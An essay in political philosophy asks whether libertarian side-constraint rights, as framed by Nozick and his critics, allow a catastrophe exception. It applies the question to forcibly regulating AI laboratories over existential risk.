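# Catastrophe exceptions to libertarian rights and the case of existential AI risk

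## What are rights as side constraints, and what did Nozick leave open?

Libertarian political theories give individuals strong rights over their bodies, property and agreements, and let a government use force for little besides protecting those rights. A catastrophe exception permits infringing such rights when nothing else will avert a sufficiently terrible outcome. Libertarians disagree about whether their theory can include such an exception. Much of the debate starts from one sentence in a footnote by the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002), who raised the question but declined to answer it.

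Nozick (1974) opens *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by claiming that individuals have rights, and that these rights forbid any person or group to treat them in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* says people hold these rights in a "state of nature", a condition without government. The rights come before any law or social contract, and legislators have to respect them too. They are also negative rights. Your right to life, for example, obliges others not to kill you but doesn't oblige them to feed or protect you.

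### Constraints and goals

Nozick treats the rights of others as *side constraints*, which rule out certain acts and leave you free to pursue your goals, whatever they are, with the acts that remain. He rejects what he calls a "utilitarianism of rights", the view that we should act so as to minimise the total number of rights violations. This view keeps the structure of utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness, but replaces the goal of maximising happiness with that of minimising violations.

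Nozick illustrates the difference with a mob, enraged by a crime, that is killing and burning its way through part of a town. Someone could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. *Nozick on Rights*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, makes this person a sheriff and adds numbers: if he executes one innocent person, ten other innocent people will not die in the riot. The choice is then between one killing by the sheriff and ten by the mob. For someone who treats rights as a goal, only the total matters, so the sheriff should frame the man and hang him. For someone who treats rights as side constraints, the sheriff may not execute the man, even to prevent ten deaths, because he would himself be killing an innocent person.

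According to the Pomona College notes, Nozick recognises a constraint against killing the innocent man but no duty to protect the other ten, so the sheriff does not face conflicting duties. He may still save the ten by any means that wrongs nobody, such as posting deputies or evacuating the neighbourhood. Many philosophers still find it paradoxical that a concern for rights should forbid the act that would result in the fewest violations.

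### The separateness of persons

In defending side constraints, Nozick grants that each of us sometimes accepts a cost for a larger benefit, as when we go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later. He denies that some people must likewise bear costs so that others can gain more, because society is not a further person who suffers the cost and then enjoys the benefit. When the sheriff hangs the innocent man, other people gain but the man gets nothing in return, and "his is the only life he has". Using him this way overlooks the fact that he is a separate person.

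Suppose a friend lends you a tool on condition that you never use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a stated amount. The object is still a tool even for that use, because a large enough gain would permit it. It stops being a tool in that respect only if no gain can lift the limit. Nozick wants people to have this stronger protection, particularly against physical aggression.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that John Rawls, the main target of the book's second part, had already made nearly the same complaint against utilitarianism. Rawls concluded that just principles are those that separate persons would all accept under suitable conditions. Nozick drew the more direct conclusion that nobody may impose a sacrifice on one person to benefit others.

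The encyclopedia sets out a utilitarian reply to both arguments. A utilitarian need not believe in a social super-person. He can hold that it is rational to reduce costs wherever they fall, and that in the trip to the dentist they all happen to fall on one person. To answer him, Nozick has to say that weighing costs against benefits makes sense only within a single life. Even then, it might follow that the innocent man has no duty to volunteer for the gallows, but it does not yet follow that the sheriff wrongs him by putting him there. On the basis of rights, Nozick adds that people can shape their lives by an overall plan, and that this is how they give their lives meaning. But he says in the preface that the book contains no precise theory of the moral basis of rights. This gap matters for catastrophes, since it is hard to tell how strong a constraint is without knowing what justifies it.

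### Non-aggression and the minimal state

Nozick uses the same premise to derive what libertarians usually call the non-aggression principle, which forbids starting the use of force against another's person or property. He argues from the form of morality to its content. If morality contains side constraints at all, the best explanation is that individuals are distinct and are not resources for one another, and this premise is strong enough to rule out aggression too. Anyone who rejects the principle must therefore give up side constraints entirely, explain them another way, or show that starting aggression is compatible with taking people's separateness seriously. Nozick calls this argument a promising sketch and admits that it is incomplete. It rules out sacrificing one person for another, but it needs further steps to rule out forcing people for their own good.

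The principle forbids starting force, so it leaves room for defence. Nozick extends this to defence against people who are not to blame. If someone throws a man down a well at you, the man is an innocent threat, and Nozick thinks the usual ban on violence against the innocent does not settle what you may do to him. The principle also does not explain by itself what counts as aggression. If I pull a wallet out of your hand, whether I have attacked you or recovered my property depends on whose wallet it is, so we need an account of rights before we can apply the principle.

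Nozick defends a minimal state, also known as the night-watchman state, as a government that could respect such a principle. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, defines a state as an organisation that claims and exercises a monopoly on the central uses of coercive force over a broad area. Nozick's minimal state protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little more. It may not force some citizens to help others, or prohibit an activity for the good of the person who engages in it.

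Nozick had to defend even a minimal state against other libertarians. Warren recounts how Roy Childs wrote in 1969 to the novelist Ayn Rand, who opposed all initiation of force but favoured a minimal state. Childs asked what her state would do if a citizen set up a rival protection service. Closing the rival down would be initiating force, but leaving the rival alone would deny the state its monopoly, so it would not be a state. The first part of Nozick's book tries to escape this dilemma by describing how a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren thinks the attempt fails at every step.

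The problem is so hard because Nozick and his anarchist critics both assume that people may not do through a state what they may not do to one another. Nozick holds that a protective organisation has only the rights that its members transfer to it, and that when they combine, "No new rights and powers arise". People can pool different rights, so if one person may do half of a task and another may do the other half, together they may do the whole. But no individual has a right of the form "you may do this if 51 percent of the others agree", so a vote cannot create a power that none of the voters had. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* likewise says that if Smith may not violate Jones's rights, neither may a large group that Smith belongs to or leads.

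A libertarian therefore cannot reserve a catastrophe exception for governments just because they are governments. Officials may infringe someone's rights to avert a disaster only if some private person had that permission first, because parliament cannot create it, even in an emergency.

### Crossing, infringing and violating

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around an area in moral space. He calls any act that enters this area a *boundary crossing*, whether or not the act is wrong. Consent can make a crossing permissible, as when a surgeon cuts a willing patient. Nozick asks whether crossings without consent should be forbidden altogether or allowed if the person is compensated, and he answers that some may be allowed with full compensation. By this he means compensation that leaves the person no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy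 finds this hard to reconcile with his talk of inviolable individuals, because payment makes up for the person's loss but not for being used without consent.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher, drew a further distinction that is needed for discussing catastrophes. To *infringe* a right is to act against it, and to *violate* a right is to infringe it wrongly, so there may be infringements that are not violations. In a well-known example by Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's locked cabin to stay alive. Most people think he acts permissibly. In Thomson's terms, we can add that the owner still had a right that the hiker stay out, which he infringed but did not violate.

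Some philosophers deny that it is ever permissible to infringe a right. On their view, which Shafer-Landau describes, a right has its exceptions built in. If the hiker may enter, then the owner's right never extended to keeping people out in a blizzard, and the hiker infringed nothing. The hiker may enter on either view, but whether doing so infringes the owner's right bears on whether anyone owes her an apology or compensation for the door.

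### The footnote

The footnote, on pages 29–30, mostly concerns the technical question of whether one could rewrite a side constraint as a goal. A person might give his own violations of rights infinite negative weight, so that no number of violations by others could outweigh one of his. Nozick regards such devices as gimmicks. He also concedes that refuting the goal view would not establish the constraint view, since other structures are possible and philosophers have worked out too few of them.

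Then, in the last sentence, he asks whether a side constraint is absolute. The alternative he names is that constraints "may be violated in order to avoid catastrophic moral horror". That would raise the further matter of "what the resulting structure might look like". He hopes, he writes, "largely to avoid" the question. (In Thomson's terms he should have written "infringed", since an act that morality permits violates nothing.)

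Nozick presents this as a single question, but it contains two. The first is whether the constraints are absolute, which has a yes-or-no answer. A right is absolute if no consequence, however bad, can make it permissible to infringe it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011) reports that deontologists, who hold that there are things we must not do to people even in pursuit of good ends, disagree on this point. Traditional Roman Catholic moral theology forbids ever intentionally killing an innocent person. Other deontologists allow a constraint to be infringed, especially where nothing else would avoid a catastrophe. If the mob in the sheriff example had a weapon that would kill ten million people, an absolute constraint would require the sheriff to give the same answer as he did when ten lives were at stake.

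The question about structure arises only for those who think that the sheriff may now act. They have to explain what changed between ten deaths and ten million. Perhaps the constraint gives way at some number, but they must then say whether it gives way completely, so that above that number the sheriff simply minimises deaths. They must also say which harms count. Ten million deaths surely do, but it is less clear whether ten million broken arms or ten million thefts would. Finally, they must say whether the man on the gallows still has a right, which the sheriff infringes, or whether his right has lapsed. Nozick does not define "catastrophic moral horror", so without answers to such questions, the sheriff is left to decide what the phrase means.

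Nozick left the question open, which is consistent with the book's preface, where he argues for publishing work that has unresolved questions. Readers have since disagreed about which way he leaned. Warren, for one, argues that the case for the minimal state implicitly relies on rights that are not absolute.

### Existential AI risk

Existential AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control of its future. The size of that chance is disputed, but the death of everyone is a strong candidate for a catastrophic moral horror. Cases about mobs and sheriffs are mostly discussed in seminars, whereas proposals to reduce AI risk are matters for legislatures. These proposals include licences for training the most capable systems, limits on who may buy and run the specialised chips, and bans on some lines of research. Such measures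 restrict property, contract and inquiry, and they fall on people who have not yet harmed anyone. A firm that buys its chips, hires willing engineers and sells to willing customers has, on the face of it, not initiated force against anyone, but officials who shut its data centre over its objections do initiate force. Unless the danger the firm creates already counts as aggression, or the firm has agreed to such controls, a minimal state may close the data centre only if the side constraints have an exception.

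## What did Nozick himself think about catastrophes?

Libertarians who want a catastrophe exception could cite Nozick in support if he believed in one. Some commentators take his footnote at face value and think he had not made up his mind. Others think he tacitly admitted that rights have thresholds, meaning that a right gives way once respecting it would do enough harm. One can also treat the footnote as a marginal remark, since the rest of the book does not seem to depend on it.

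### Evidence from the book and around it

Nozick's wording suggests that he was agnostic. He names two possibilities and chooses neither, and Warren comments that he "explicitly punts". The preface makes this reading more plausible because Nozick defends unfinished work there. He complains that philosophers force their material into a fixed shape and quickly photograph it before anything bulges out, although they usually know where their views are weakest.

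He might still have leaned towards treating side constraints as absolute, since his main argument for them suggests that they are. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that "There is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others", and he doesn't limit how many others there may be. If one man's death cannot be outweighed because nobody enjoys the total gain, it is hard to see why ten million beneficiaries should make a difference when ten do not. The comparison with the borrowed tool also suggests that the constraints are absolute.

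Boaheng (2007), in *Nozick's Non-Libertarianism*, argues that Nozick tacitly admits exceptions to rights. He asks why Nozick would mention exceptions at all if he thought rights were inviolable. Mentioning them is weak evidence by itself, because an honest writer may raise a difficulty he cannot resolve. But Boaheng also points to a passage about ten pages after the footnote, where Nozick asks whether one may cause a person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. Nozick suggests that the constraint may relax when the suffering is human and perhaps, to a lesser extent, when it is animal. However, the person in this example loses very little, so we cannot infer from it whether Nozick would let the sheriff hang someone.

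Nozick's 1971 essay "On the Randian Argument" gives better evidence. In a note, he sets aside the question of whether one may violate the rights of innocent people to prevent monstrous deeds by others. He adds that "perhaps avoiding great moral horror swamps people's rights", in which case one could be justified in knowingly doing something that would kill innocent people. Three years before the book was published, then, he took an exception seriously even for killing. But he wrote "perhaps", and he was discussing horrors that other people cause deliberately.

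In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) he went further and denied that any feature of an act makes it wrong without exception, since another feature may outweigh it. He also wrote that *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* had treated side constraints as exceptionless, but with "one cautionary footnote" about possible exceptions in extreme situations. Boaheng takes this as confirmation that the footnote was more than a slip. It does show that Nozick remembered the footnote and meant it, but he remembered it as a caution attached to an exceptionless theory.

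Boaheng also argues that the exception undermines Nozick's own theory. Nozick had objected that Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, uses the better-off as means. If moral horror can override rights, Rawls can reply that the poor sometimes face horrors too. A state might likewise tax people to care for those too disabled to look after themselves, and it would then no longer be minimal. Nozick could answer that rights are absolute outside catastrophes. Boaheng replies that this would make nearly everyone an absolutist, including the egalitarian Ronald Dworkin, who thinks extraordinary social costs can override rights.

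This may be a good reason not to call Nozick's rights absolute, but it does not show that they would be as weak as the rights his rivals defend. A right that can be overridden only to prevent millions of deaths leaves much less room for taxation than one that can be overridden to relieve ordinary poverty. The strength of the objection therefore depends on where the threshold lies, which Nozick never specifies.

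### The water hole

Nozick discusses one case in the book that looks very much like a catastrophe exception. A man owns a water hole in a desert, and every other water hole dries up through no fault of his own. Nozick says the man may not charge whatever he likes. Boaheng suggests the footnote might explain why, since the owner's right would yield to save the lives of the thirsty.

Nozick rejects this explanation in the text. He relies instead on the "Lockean proviso", a condition he adapts from John Locke, under which nobody may turn an unowned thing into permanent property if this worsens the position of others who can no longer use it. Every later owner's title carries the same condition. When the other wells fail, the owner's right therefore does not extend to keeping the thirsty away, and nothing external has to override it. Nozick adds that overridden rights "leave a trace", which is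 absent here, and cites his 1968 paper on the subject. In Thomson's terms, a traveller who drinks from the well infringes no right, whereas if the catastrophe overrode the owner's right, the traveller would still infringe it.

Nozick concedes that the proviso may give the same results as a rule about catastrophes, because private property makes people so much better off that only a disaster could push them below the baseline. But the results can differ. He imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The researcher does not breach the proviso, even if patients need the drug to stay alive, because he has not made anything scarce that others could have used. If a plague threatened everyone and only this drug could stop it, officials could not justify seizing it under the proviso and would need the exception that the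 footnote leaves open. The proviso would not help the sheriff either, because it limits property in things, and the innocent man's life was never something others could appropriate.

This supports the view that the footnote is marginal to the book's argument. Nozick did without an exception where one would have been convenient, and wondered whether overriding rights would be "ad hoc". But he clearly thought that a right could be overridden and still be a right, so he had no conceptual reason to rule out an exception.

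### Warren's three conceptions of rights

Warren also thinks that we should look elsewhere in the book for the place where Nozick weakens rights. He distinguishes three conceptions:

- *Absolute rights*: Any boundary crossing without consent is wrong. Only clearheaded and informed consent can make a crossing permissible.
- *Bounded absolute rights*: A crossing without consent is wrong if consent was possible, no moral catastrophe is imminent, and the purpose is not to avoid a different crossing.
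- *Restricted rights*: Crossings without consent are permissible in some further situations as well.

Each limit on the bounded conception has its own example. A doctor on an aeroplane may treat an unconscious passenger who cannot consent. Professor Evil designs a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button, and natural-rights theorists disagree about whether his rights protect him. Someone running from an axe murderer may be able to escape only by crossing the corner of a neighbour's land.

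Warren does not accept the bounded conception himself. He doubts that one may cross a boundary just to avoid another crossing, and he thinks ordinary self-defence covers much of what people want from a catastrophe clause. In his view, one may kill a mad scientist to save the world, because the scientist is an aggressor, but one may not torture an innocent child to save the world from Martian blackmailers. He refuses a catastrophe exception in cases like the child's, where self-defence gives no permission and the exception would matter most.

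According to Warren, Nozick departs even from bounded absolute rights when he explains how a minimal state could arise. In Nozick's account, most people in an area come to hire the same protection agency. It forbids the remaining independents to enforce their rights against its clients by methods that it considers unreliable or knows too little about. In return it offers them its own services, at a reduced price if necessary. The independents have not agreed to this, although the agency could have asked them, and no catastrophe is looming. Warren distinguishes starting a boundary crossing from merely making one more likely. An armed robber entering your home has started one, whereas a group of known robbers meeting for pizza has not. This distinction counts against defending the ban as a way to prevent a crossing, the punishment of an innocent client, because the ban also covers methods that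 nobody has shown to be risky.

Nozick would reply that the agency violates no rights if it compensates the people its ban disadvantages. Warren thinks the rights are restricted for that very reason, because considerations of risk and payment can now override them in everyday circumstances. If Warren is right, Nozick left open whether a right may be overridden to prevent the end of the world, but held that it may be overridden, with compensation, to avoid the risk of an unfair trial. A libertarian who wants a precedent for coercing people who have not attacked anyone would then do better to cite Nozick's rules on risk than his footnote.

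### The missing argument for side constraints

Nozick's critics also doubt that his argument establishes absolute constraints. Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), praises Nozick's account of what a morality with side constraints would look like. But he finds an "illicit slide" from "some" to "all", or more exactly from "to some extent" to "entirely". If we agree that the sheriff may not hang one man to save ten, we accept that side constraints carry some moral weight. It doesn't follow that they make up all of enforceable morality, or that they hold whatever the consequences.

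The chapter appears in *The Cambridge Companion to Nozick's Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, edited by Bader and Meadowcroft. The volume's introduction describes Arneson's alternative. He thinks Nozick's arguments support at most a moderate view, in which constraints and outcomes both matter and further principles govern how to weigh them against each other. The answer to the first half of Nozick's question is then that the constraints are not absolute. The answer to the second half, about the resulting structure, would have to come from the weighing principles.

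Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher who wrote the Stanford encyclopedia's entry, agrees that Nozick never properly defended side constraints, and he tries to supply the defence in *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005). He starts from Samuel Scheffler's idea of a personal prerogative, a permission not to sacrifice yourself for the best overall outcome. This means the innocent man need not volunteer for the gallows, but the prerogative alone leaves the sheriff free to drag him there. Mack argues that the reason for granting the prerogative also requires a restriction on everyone else, who may not stop the man from exercising it, even for the overall good.

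Even if this argument succeeds, it does not obviously make the constraint absolute. If the man may refuse to die for ten strangers but not for ten million, a constraint that exists to protect his refusal would seem to lapse at ten million too. The argument supports an absolute constraint only if the prerogative holds however many lives are at stake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mack himself lists among Nozick's omissions the hard question of why rights always trump well-being, "except perhaps" where catastrophe threatens.

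### Nozick's later views

Nozick returned to politics in a short chapter of *The Examined Life* (1989), where he called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate". Warren recounts that Nozick now thought he had considered only the purpose of government and neglected its meaning. He thought that when a democracy officially takes up a problem, its citizens jointly express concern about it, and that this could justify taxing even those who are not concerned. He suggested that people with moral objections to a programme could withhold their money from it if they paid an extra 5 percent towards other things. He also favoured laws against discrimination and said we need not decide whether they override a right to discriminate or whether no such right exists. Warren concludes that rights had stopped mattering to Nozick.

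None of these policies responds to a catastrophe. If Nozick was willing to infringe property rights to express concern, he would presumably have done so to save humanity. But by then he no longer defended the strict constraints to which the footnote was an exception, so we can learn little from the chapter about where he would have put a threshold in 1974.

Boaheng and Cooper (2011), in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, see more continuity. They collect material from the later books that conflicts with the view that a state may enforce only negative rights, which Nozick came to call the "ethic of respect". They then suggest rereading the footnote, which they describe as acknowledging that it is morally permissible to violate that ethic in cases of catastrophic moral horror. On this reading, the later Nozick broadened an exception that he had already acknowledged in 1974.

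According to Boaheng's thesis, the later Nozick arranges ethics in layers and allows us to depart from the ethic of respect, as little as possible, when this achieves enough at a higher layer. Boaheng also connects the footnote to Nozick's later support for limiting inheritance, with extreme poverty alongside immense wealth as the horror to be avoided. But in the footnote Nozick asks whether rights may be violated to avoid such a horror, without saying that they may. And if inherited wealth can bring about a catastrophic moral horror, the word "catastrophic" no longer distinguishes an emergency from an ordinary policy dispute.

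Nozick himself played down the change. In 1997 he spoke only of "reservations about some of the views" in the book (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*). When Sanchez asked him in *An Interview with Robert Nozick* (2001) whether he would again call himself a libertarian, Nozick said that he had never stopped, though he was "no longer as hardcore" as before. He pointed to his last book, *Invariances* (2001), where he says that societies should make only the ethics of respect mandatory. When the journalist Matt Yglesias suggested that Nozick had stopped opposing redistributive taxation on philosophical grounds, Sanchez answered with this passage in *A Postscript on Nozick* (2011), and Yglesias backed off.

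A. R. Lacey, in *The later ethics and politics*, a chapter of his book on Nozick, thinks Nozick moved away from his original libertarianism, while Bader and Meadowcroft think he kept most of his libertarian commitments. Sanchez did not ask Nozick about catastrophes, and even a complete return to libertarianism would not tell us his view, because libertarians disagree about them. Taken strictly, the passage in *Invariances* would forbid coercing anyone who respects the rights of others, but Nozick offers it as a general rule for societies, not as a ruling on emergencies.

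### What the text settles

Nozick's footnote, as he wrote it in 1974, is still best read as agnostic about whether rights have a catastrophe exception. He had thought about an exception, and by 1981 he no longer believed in exceptionless moral principles, but *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* neither asserts an exception nor relies on one. Since he gives no threshold, someone who wants to close an AI laboratory by force can cite him as raising the question, but she would have to develop her own theory of the exception and reconcile it with his argument from the separateness of persons.

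## May one right be infringed to prevent many violations?

A defender of coercion in emergencies might not need an exception for catastrophes. If rights violations are bad, perhaps anyone may infringe a right whenever this prevents more violations of the same kind. The sheriff could then hang the innocent man to save ten people, not just to save ten million. Nozick and other defenders of side constraints reject this reasoning, but it is surprisingly hard to say where it goes wrong.

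### The paradox of deontology

Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, credits Nozick with being the first to draw attention to the problem, which philosophers now call the paradox of deontology. Applied to the sheriff, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rights forbid killing innocent people because such killings are bad and ought not to happen.
2. Ten such killings are worse than one.
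3. If a rule forbids an act because acts of that kind are bad, one may perform the act when nothing else would prevent a larger number of them.
4. Nothing except hanging an innocent man will stop the mob from killing ten innocent people.
5. Therefore, the sheriff may hang him.

Premise 4 only describes the case, so anyone who wants to keep the constraint must reject one of the first three. The same problem arises for lesser duties. Portmore points out in *Consequentializing Constraints* that ordinary morality forbids breaking a promise even to prevent two other people from each breaking a comparable one.

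In *The Paradox of Deontology*, Bruns (2021) separates a puzzle about rationality, whether someone can coherently care about rights without minimising violations, from a puzzle about value, whether a morality under which more violations happen is worth following. Bruns thinks earlier solutions failed because they conflated the two.

Nozick mainly asks whether it is coherent to refuse to infringe one right to prevent other violations, and his example is taxation. In the passage reprinted as *Side constraints*, he describes an "ultraminimal state", which monopolises force except in immediate self-defence but protects only those who buy its services. A night-watchman state protects everyone, so it appears to make some people pay to protect others. Someone who cares about rights but prefers the ultraminimal state seems inconsistent, because that state leaves the poor unprotected. Nozick answers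 that this person would be inconsistent only if they accepted a utilitarianism of rights. If rights are side constraints, they can refuse to tax one person to prevent violations against another. This makes the refusal coherent but doesn't show which premise is false.

### Duties relative to the agent

Many deontologists reject premise 3 because they think duties are relative to the agent. A parent has a duty to care for her own children that strangers do not share. Similarly, the sheriff has a duty not to kill, which differs from a duty to keep the number of killings low. Burri discusses a version by Thomas Nagel, who holds that an evil we intend is magnified from our own point of view, so it can seem larger to us than a greater evil that someone else commits.

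Burri objects that this explains at most why the sheriff need not hang the man. If hanging him would be better from an impartial point of view, why is the sheriff not allowed to adopt that view? Nagel himself doubts that anyone can give a compelling argument against allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontological ethics adds that the focus on one's own agency has a "narcissistic flavor", since each of us avoids doing wrong while the world gets much worse.

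In an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), Frances Kamm tested the reply with a different case. Suppose I have set a bomb that will kill five people, and I can stop it only by killing someone else. Either way I am the killer, so a concern with my own killings favours killing one person instead of five. Kamm thinks I still may not do it. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) also objects that agent-relativity gives no guidance when all the killings would be one's own. We could make the duty relative to time as well, so that it forbids me to kill now, whatever I did earlier. That would support Kamm's verdict, but it is hard to see why the present moment should matter so much.

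*Moral Goals vs. Side-Constraints* (2005), a post by the consequentialist Richard Yetter Chappell on his blog Philosophy, et cetera, presents an objection from Derek Parfit. Suppose that Ann and Ben will each violate three rights, and that each can reduce either their own total by one or the other's by two. If both reduce their own total, each commits two violations, but if both help the other, each commits only one. A morality that tells everyone to minimise their own violations is therefore self-defeating when everyone follows it. Chappell concedes that a deontologist can deny having any such aim, because a constraint doesn't set a goal, even that of minimising one's own violations. But a deontologist who replies this way can no longer explain the constraint by how bad their own violations are from their own point of view.

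In *Constraints, you, and your victims*, Steuwer (2023) tries to defend the agent-based reply by basing it on the relation between the agent and her would-be victims. This version is less open to the charge of self-absorption, because the sheriff refuses on account of what he owes the man rather than to avoid doing wrong himself.

### Inviolability

Kamm explains the constraint by appeal to the victim rather than the agent. She rejects premise 1 because she thinks rights do more than prevent bad events. They also express a person's status, which depends on what morality permits others to do to her. If the sheriff were permitted to hang one man to save ten, everyone, including the ten, would be someone whom others may kill for that purpose. If he is not permitted to, the mob still wrongs the ten, but it doesn't lower their status, because breaking a moral rule doesn't change what morality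 permits. Richardson quotes Kamm's 1992 remark that the permission, "not any actual violation", makes people less inviolable. On Kamm's view, then, a constraint that lets more killings happen doesn't defeat its own purpose.

Shelly Kagan objects that people have another kind of status, which rises with how much others may do to save them. Forbidding the hanging makes everyone more inviolable but less "saveable", and Kamm needs a reason to prefer inviolability. In the interview, she answers that we should measure saveability one person at a time, by asking how much we could take from one person to save another. You might give up a valuable jug to save a large collection of knick-knacks, but this would not show that any single knick-knack is precious. Voorhoeve replies that we can learn something about each knick-knack's value from how many it takes to justify losing the jug. He seems to be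 right, since each is worth more if it takes ten than if it takes a thousand.

Burri also accepts Kagan's objection, and she stops arguing that inviolability makes us more important. She argues instead that a high degree of inviolability fits the kind of creature we are, because rational beings who plan their lives need authority over their own bodies and minds. Michael Otsuka objects that such authority should also include the power to enforce our rights, even at the expense of innocent third parties. Burri agrees that it includes enforcement but denies that it extends to harming bystanders.

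These arguments offer the most promising defence of constraints against small-scale trade-offs, but they do not make rights absolute, because inviolability comes in degrees. If others may kill someone only to save ten million people, that person is nearly as inviolable as someone they may never kill. Kamm speaks of constraints with "high thresholds", and Burri calls our rights stringent but not absolute.

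### Do wrongs to different people add up?

Nozick's argument from the separateness of persons gives us a reason to doubt premise 2, which seems the safest of the three. Each of the mob's ten victims would suffer only one wrong. If wrongs to different people don't add up, the ten killings are no worse than the one, and the sheriff would not improve anything by hanging the man.

The Stanford entry explains why few deontologists accept this. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and you can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think you may turn it, and that doing so is better. But if wrongs do not add up because no single person suffers the total, neither do harms. Five deaths would then be no worse than one, and you would have no reason to turn the trolley. Worse, if it were heading for the one worker, you would have no reason *not* to turn it towards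 the five.

Kamm also thinks numbers matter. If we could protect either one person or five others from a rights violation without mistreating anyone, we should protect the five. So she accepts premise 2 and relies on inviolability to explain why the sheriff may not act on it.

The view that ten killings are no worse than one is even harder to accept for catastrophes. It implies that ten million killings are no worse than one, which leaves us unable to explain why a government should protect a city before a farmhouse. Some deontologists try to avoid this problem by saying we should save the larger group because each additional person's life deserves acknowledgement, without summing the lives. But if each additional person can count in favour of a rescue, we need a further reason why ten million of them could never count enough to justify hanging one man.

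### Newer arguments against constraints

Chappell has since made a different argument against constraints in a blog post, *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), and a talk, *Preference and Prevention* (2022). Five murderers are each about to kill someone, and Protagonist can prevent this only by killing a sixth person. If the constraint matters, we should want him to respect it, so we should prefer five killings to one killing that prevents the five. If he kills the sixth person but fails to prevent the murders, six people die. This is surely far worse than if he had succeeded, since five more people are dead. But we have already ranked success below the original five killings. Six killings must then be worse than five by more than the value of saving five lives, although the difference is a single killing. Otherwise we have to say that it doesn't matter much whether the five survive.

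A deontologist could reply that constraints limit what Protagonist may do but don't determine what the rest of us should hope for. Chappell thinks that a constraint would hardly matter if we had no general reason to want people to respect it. His argument works best against constraints that hold when the numbers are small. Someone who believes in a catastrophe exception already prefers one killing to ten million, so she would reject the argument's first step.

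*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) draws on a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk. Three people, A, B and C, are inside closed suitcases. Two of the suitcases lie on a trolley track and the third is on a footbridge above it. The trolley will kill the two people on the track unless you push the third suitcase in front of it, which will kill the person inside. You don't know who is where, so pushing lowers each person's risk of death from two thirds to one third.

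A deontologist who refuses to push rejects an act that is in everyone's interest. A deontologist who agrees to push faces a problem if pushing takes an hour and they will see who is inside after half an hour. Pushing is then no longer in everyone's interest, so they have to stop, having traumatised the occupant for nothing. Caspar Hare makes refusal harder to defend by dividing the push into three steps, each of which lowers one person's risk and affects nobody else.

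The blogger concludes that deontologists have no plausible reply, but libertarians can appeal to consent, which they care about more than expected benefit. A libertarian who cannot ask the three people might treat them like the unconscious aeroplane passenger in Warren's example and start pushing. Once he can see the occupant, he can ask for the man's consent, and he should stop if the man refuses. The wasted half hour counts against this view, though it does not obviously refute it. AI regulation resembles the suitcase case in that extinction would kill developers too, so closing their laboratories might lower their own risk of death. But officials can ask the developers, and a minimal state is not permitted to force people to be safer for their own good.

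### Minimising and catastrophe compared

A *minimiser*, someone who accepts a utilitarianism of rights, believes he may kill one innocent person to prevent two murders. He also believes he may kill 9,999,999 to prevent ten million, since that still leaves one fewer murder. By comparison, a believer in a catastrophe exception might set her threshold at a million deaths, whatever their cause.

| Proposed act | Absolute constraint | Minimiser | Catastrophe exception at one million deaths |
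|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one person to prevent two murders | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Kill one person to prevent ten million murders | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Kill one person to prevent an asteroid from killing ten million | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

The last row shows that the minimiser is not simply more willing to infringe rights, because he aims to reduce rights violations and an asteroid strike isn't one. Killing someone to deflect the asteroid would add a violation without preventing any.

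### Volokh's asteroid

In *Asteroid defense and libertarianism*, a 2011 post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Sasha Volokh held that taxation infringes rights, but that governments may tax people to pay for police, courts and an army because these protect rights "to some greater extent". He doubted that it would be morally legitimate to tax people to protect the Earth from an asteroid, though he agreed that the US Constitution lets Congress spend tax money on this. It was not obvious to him that an asteroid violates anyone's rights, any more than lightning or a falling tree does.

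He allowed for one exception. If news of the asteroid would cause looting and other rights violations, the government could tax people to prevent those violations. The exception would not apply if the public did not know about the asteroid.

The economist Bryan Caplan had offered the asteroid as a *reductio ad absurdum* of Volokh's view. Volokh answered that a reductio doesn't work against "someone who's willing to be absurd", but he admitted that the conclusion made him uncomfortable and said he was open to persuasion. TaxProf Blog listed nine posts from the quarrel that followed. The economist Brad DeLong titled one of his posts "Empirical Proof that America's Libertarians Are Completely Insane", and Ilya Somin complained that DeLong had misrepresented his position.

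Chappell gave a more useful objection in his 2005 post, arguing that being killed by a person is not intrinsically worse than being killed by natural causes. If so, it is unclear why a government should tax people to stop murderers but not asteroids. Volokh could reply that governments exist to enforce rights, not to prevent misfortunes, but this restriction on what a government may aim at needs its own argument. A libertarian who already lets the government infringe one right to protect others can hardly defend the restriction by saying that rights are inviolable.

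The exception for looting makes the position even stranger, because it could justify a tax to prevent the theft of a thousand televisions but not one to prevent eight billion deaths. Volokh's general principle is also broader than he may have intended. He mentions only taxation, but if we may infringe rights whenever this protects rights to a greater extent, a sheriff may hang an innocent man to stop a mob from killing several others.

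### Can an AI system violate rights?

AI regulation is harder to classify than asteroid defence, because it is unclear whether an AI system can violate rights, as a murderer does, or can only cause harm, as an asteroid does. Whether a minimiser may close a data centre by force depends on who, if anyone, would violate rights if AI destroyed humanity.

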